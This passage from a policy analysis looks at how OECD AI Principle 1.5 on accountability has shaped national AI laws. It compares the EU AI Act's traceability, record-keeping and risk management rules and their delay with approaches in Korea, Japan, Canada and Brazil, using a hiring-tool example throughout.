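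The guidance contains little evidence that companies already do what it recommends. The OECD cites a World Benchmarking Alliance assessment of 150 companies, of which 47 had published AI principles by 2023, 14 of them since investors began a campaign the year before. Publishing principles is only part of the guidance's first step.

The Hiroshima code has a reporting framework through which developers describe how they manage risks. These reports could give customers some of the information they need for their own due diligence, but they are the developers' own accounts. The OECD suggests that a customer of a high-risk supplier ask which codes the supplier has committed to, and then what risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did about them and whether it provided any remedy. The answers about risks and remedy would be more useful to the retailer than knowing that the supplier had signed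 a code.

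## How national laws and frameworks have used the principle

Governments have used the Recommendation in different ways, and its effect is hard to judge without distinguishing them. Some laws and frameworks cite the OECD Principles as a source. Others adopt an OECD definition, usually that of an AI system, and set their own duties. Many more impose duties that resemble Principle 1.5, without any sign that they were based on it.

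The number of Adherents is still growing. Saudi Arabia has joined and is one of ten non-member Adherents, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. With the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48 countries. *AI Watch*, a guide to AI rules by the law firm White & Case, notes that governments that join remain free to choose their methods.

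### Texts that name the OECD Principles

The G20 AI Principles of June 2019 repeat the OECD's original sentence on accountability. They brought it to governments that had not signed the Recommendation, including those of China, India and Russia. They are not binding, and they do not mention responsible business conduct because they predate the 2024 revision.

The Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that Canada and France founded, has spread the Principles further. It joined with the OECD in July 2024 to put them into practice. The OECD lists India, Senegal and Serbia among the partnership's members, and none of the three was an Adherent to the Principles at the end of 2023.

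The United Kingdom's 2023 white paper, *AI regulation: A pro-innovation approach*, set out five non-binding principles and left regulators to apply them in their own sectors. One covers accountability and governance, and another covers contestability and redress, which Principle 1.5 does not cover. According to the 2024 report to the Council, the British principles "reflect" the OECD's, are "based on" them, and align with them. Of these descriptions, only "based on" implies that the British government started from the OECD text.

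Israel's draft white paper of 2022 took a similar approach. According to the OECD, the paper drew on the Principles for a set of non-binding ethical principles and preferred rules for each sector to a single AI law.

In the United States, the voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework builds on the Principles and on the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. In 2023, the OECD in turn drew on the NIST framework for its four steps of risk management. When the OECD proposed a simplified, single-level list of lifecycle stages for the Recommendation in 2024, NIST was already using one.

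Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had used the Principles in their national AI strategies. Denmark and Ireland said they had used them in guidelines for the public sector.

The 2024 report states that countries have started "codifying" the Principles in binding law, but its examples of AI-specific regulation include no enacted statute that names the Principles. The closest example is a Canadian government document explaining a proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The document says the bill was aligned with the OECD Principles, the EU's proposed law and the NIST framework. That does not show which of the three, if any, shaped the bill.

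### Texts that borrow OECD definitions

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's November 2023 definition. Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, and the EU moved them into the definition itself.

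In the text issued by the Council of the European Union, recital 12 of the AI Act calls for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations on AI, but does not name the OECD as its source. The recital also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the retailer's staff wrote a program that rejected anyone without a driving licence, the Act would not cover it.

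The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the same definition in its Framework Convention on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and binds only the states that ratify it. According to the OECD, its drafters also used the new definition of the AI system lifecycle. They finished the text in March 2024, before the OECD Council adopted that definition in May, so they must have worked from the OECD's proposal.

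This is good evidence of influence, because the wording is distinctive and the dates fit. But a definition determines which systems a law covers, not who should be accountable for them. The EU has its own terms for that. The AI Act divides most duties between "providers", which develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and "deployers", which use it. The software company that makes the hiring tool is a provider, and the retailer is a deployer.

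### Traceability in the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns an idea much like the traceability in Principle 1.5(b) into detailed rules, but only for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That exception does not apply to systems that profile people, such as tools that score job applicants.

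| Duty | Who has it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up technical documentation (Article 11) and keep it (Article 18) | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | The lifetime of the system |
| Keep the logs it controls (Article 19) | Provider | At least 6 months |
| Keep the logs it controls (Article 26) | Deployer | At least 6 months |

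The technical documentation must show that the system meets the legal requirements and give authorities enough information to check. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a provider must keep this documentation for ten years, along with the records of its quality management system, its declaration that the system conforms to EU law, and any decisions by the outside bodies that assess some systems.

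Logs record events while a system is running. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, they must capture events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and let the deployer oversee its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

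The provider of a hiring tool has to work out which events are relevant, and companies can get this wrong. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance page, applies nearly the same minimum list to all high-risk systems, which is more than Article 12 requires.

Developers usually log technical events, such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is not enough to comply where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. The retailer's log might show that an applicant scored 41 and the cut-off was 50, but not whether a recruiter read her application or had the authority to overrule the score.

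This is persuasive as an account of what an investigator would need, but less so as a reading of the law. Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, and it concerns what the system can record. A court could find that a technical log meets that standard even if it leaves out most of what happened in the office.

The retention periods could also leave an authority without some of the evidence. In the running example, the bias is discovered a year after the retailer began using the tool. The software company would still have the technical documentation, so an authority could examine how it had built and tested the tool. But both companies might have deleted the logs of the earliest rejections. Six months is only the minimum for keeping logs, and the period must suit the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that logs from a hiring tool should be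 kept longer. Data protection law, however, discourages companies from keeping applicants' details indefinitely.

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The AI Act therefore specifies who keeps which records, for how long, who can demand them and what happens if they are missing, all of which Principle 1.5 leaves open. However, the provider keeps its documentation for the authorities. The rejected applicant could question the retailer under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but the article does not entitle her to see the files.

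The AI Act also deals with uncooperative suppliers. Suppose the retailer turns a general-purpose scoring system into a hiring tool. The retailer becomes the provider, and the original provider must give it the necessary documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and allow technical access for testing. Principle 1.5(c) only encourages such co-operation between AI actors "as appropriate", whereas the Act requires it. The original provider can avoid the obligation by clearly specifying beforehand, for example in its terms, that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

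### The delay to the EU's high-risk rules

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for recruitment tools and most other listed uses. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Article 12*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same two dates for the logging rules.

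The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

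Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments did not fix this. Raposo is largely right that little changed for record-keeping. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies provide their technical documentation in a simplified form. The amendments extended this option to slightly larger companies but left the logging duties and the ten-year period as they were.

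The delay's effect will last beyond the new dates. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The software company could launch its hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without the logs that a competitor launching a month later would need. Providers update most software often, and a significant design change ends the exemption. But the rule gives a company a reason to put off improvements, including one that would make the scores fairer.

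### Risk management in the EU, Korea and Japan

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for each high-risk AI system, which the provider must run as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the lifecycle. The provider must:

- identify and analyse known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- evaluate the risks of normal use and of foreseeable misuse
- evaluate any further risks that emerge from monitoring after sale
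- adopt measures to deal with the risks it has identified

The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before putting it on the market, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable".

Article 9 is close to Principle 1.5(c) in method but narrower in scope. The OECD asks every AI actor to manage risks according to its role, while Article 9 applies to providers, and deployers have separate obligations. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The OECD added intellectual property to its list in 2024, but Article 9 does not name it among the interests it protects. Article 9 leaves the software company to judge how large a gap between men's and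 women's scores is acceptable, but an authority can reject that judgement.

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and loan decisions. Businesses that supply such systems must draw up and carry out a risk management plan, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing what they did. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power have separate duties to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle.

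Korea's penalties are much lighter than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and a company without a proper risk management plan can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Korea had used the OECD Principles in its national strategy and ethical standards, but the risk management duties in its law resemble the EU's at least as much as the OECD's.

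Japan has kept to voluntary guidance. Its *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries published in April 2024, address developers, providers and business users separately. They encourage each group to manage risks in proportion to their seriousness, and the accountability section covers traceability and the division of responsibility between companies. The OECD reports that Japan referred to the Principles when drafting the guidelines. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it contains no fines for companies that ignore the guidance.

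Under the Japanese guidelines, the software company's legal position would therefore be the same whether or not it followed Principle 1.5. A customer such as a large retailer could still make compliance with the guidelines a condition of buying the tool, which would make them binding by contract.

### Bills in Canada and Brazil

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to document their policies, processes and safeguards. The government introduced it in 2022 as part of a larger bill, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The 2024 report to the Council, completed before the bill lapsed, lists the bill as an example of how Adherents were implementing Principle 1.5. A narrower Canadian rule requires federal institutions to publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions.

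Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 classifies AI systems by risk, sets up a supervisory authority and includes rules on civil liability, which the OECD kept separate from accountability. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### Whether similarity shows influence

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, traceability and risk management were still in Principle 1.4, on robustness and safety. The Act's rules on records and risk could have drawn on that principle, but they are unlikely to be a binding version of Principle 1.5.

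The EU AI Act also had sources within the EU. The Commission's expert group had called for traceability and accountability in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Recommendation. Article 18 more likely comes from EU product law, which had long required manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years, than from the OECD text, which sets no retention period.

Influence does not always leave such traces. Officials who negotiate at the OECD often work on AI policy at home, and they may bring back a shared vocabulary and a sense of what other governments will accept. Most Adherents that answered an OECD questionnaire reported benefits of this kind, such as guidance for national policy and closer international alignment. But these governments were assessing a commitment they had made themselves. Drafting records showing that legislators had changed a duty because of the Recommendation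 would be much stronger evidence.

Some of the OECD's examples of progress predate the Recommendation, so they cannot be effects of it. The OECD's 2024 report, for instance, illustrates progress on transparency with France's Digital Republic Law, which dates from 2016. The law fits the principle, and a government can reasonably count existing rules towards a new commitment, but this shows only that France complies with the Recommendation, not that the Recommendation changed anything.

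### The OECD's evidence of uptake

By January 2024, the OECD's policy database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by the EU and the 46 Adherents at the time. National officials supply the entries, which range from broad strategies to individual funding programmes. The total therefore shows how active governments are on AI, but it gives a research grant the same weight as a law.

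The report gives the number of initiatives for some principles:

- more than 300 for Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth and well-being
- about 290 for Principle 2.1, on research and development
- 400 for Principle 2.2, on the digital ecosystem
- more than 200 for Principle 2.4, on skills and jobs

The report gives examples for Principle 1.5 but no count. They include Korea's self-assessment checklist for AI ethics, Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, a Spanish agency to supervise AI and a unit in the Dutch data protection authority to oversee algorithms. The report does not measure whether these examples made any company more accountable. It concludes that "evidence indicates progress" on Principle 1.5, and it uses the same phrase for each of the other nine principles.

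The questionnaire, which the OECD sent to government delegates in December 2023, is more informative about obstacles. Some Adherents mentioned limited technical knowledge and a lack of resources, as well as the difficulty of turning broad principles into practical measures. They asked for training, technical standards, certification and help with drafting policy. Some also wanted the OECD to monitor and benchmark implementation, which suggests that they found the existing reports insufficient. The answers may not be representative. The report does not give the number of governments that answered the questions on obstacles. Only 17 answered a question on the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered one on its risks.

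The OECD has since developed a broader measure, *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), which combines existing and new indicators to measure national AI capabilities and track progress in implementing the Recommendation. The OECD lists a March 2026 speech by Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, that cites the index as an assessment of how countries have implemented the Recommendation. But a country can have strong AI capabilities without holding the people who use AI accountable. For example, employers in a country with excellent laboratories and plenty of computing power might still be unable to explain why their software rejected a job applicant.

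The index is also the OECD's assessment of its own standard. An independent test of Principle 1.5 would have to examine companies directly, for example by asking a sample of employers for the records behind their hiring tools and checking whether those records could explain a particular rejection. The Recommendation does not require any Adherent to allow such a test. From December 2027, authorities in the EU will be able to demand many of the same records.
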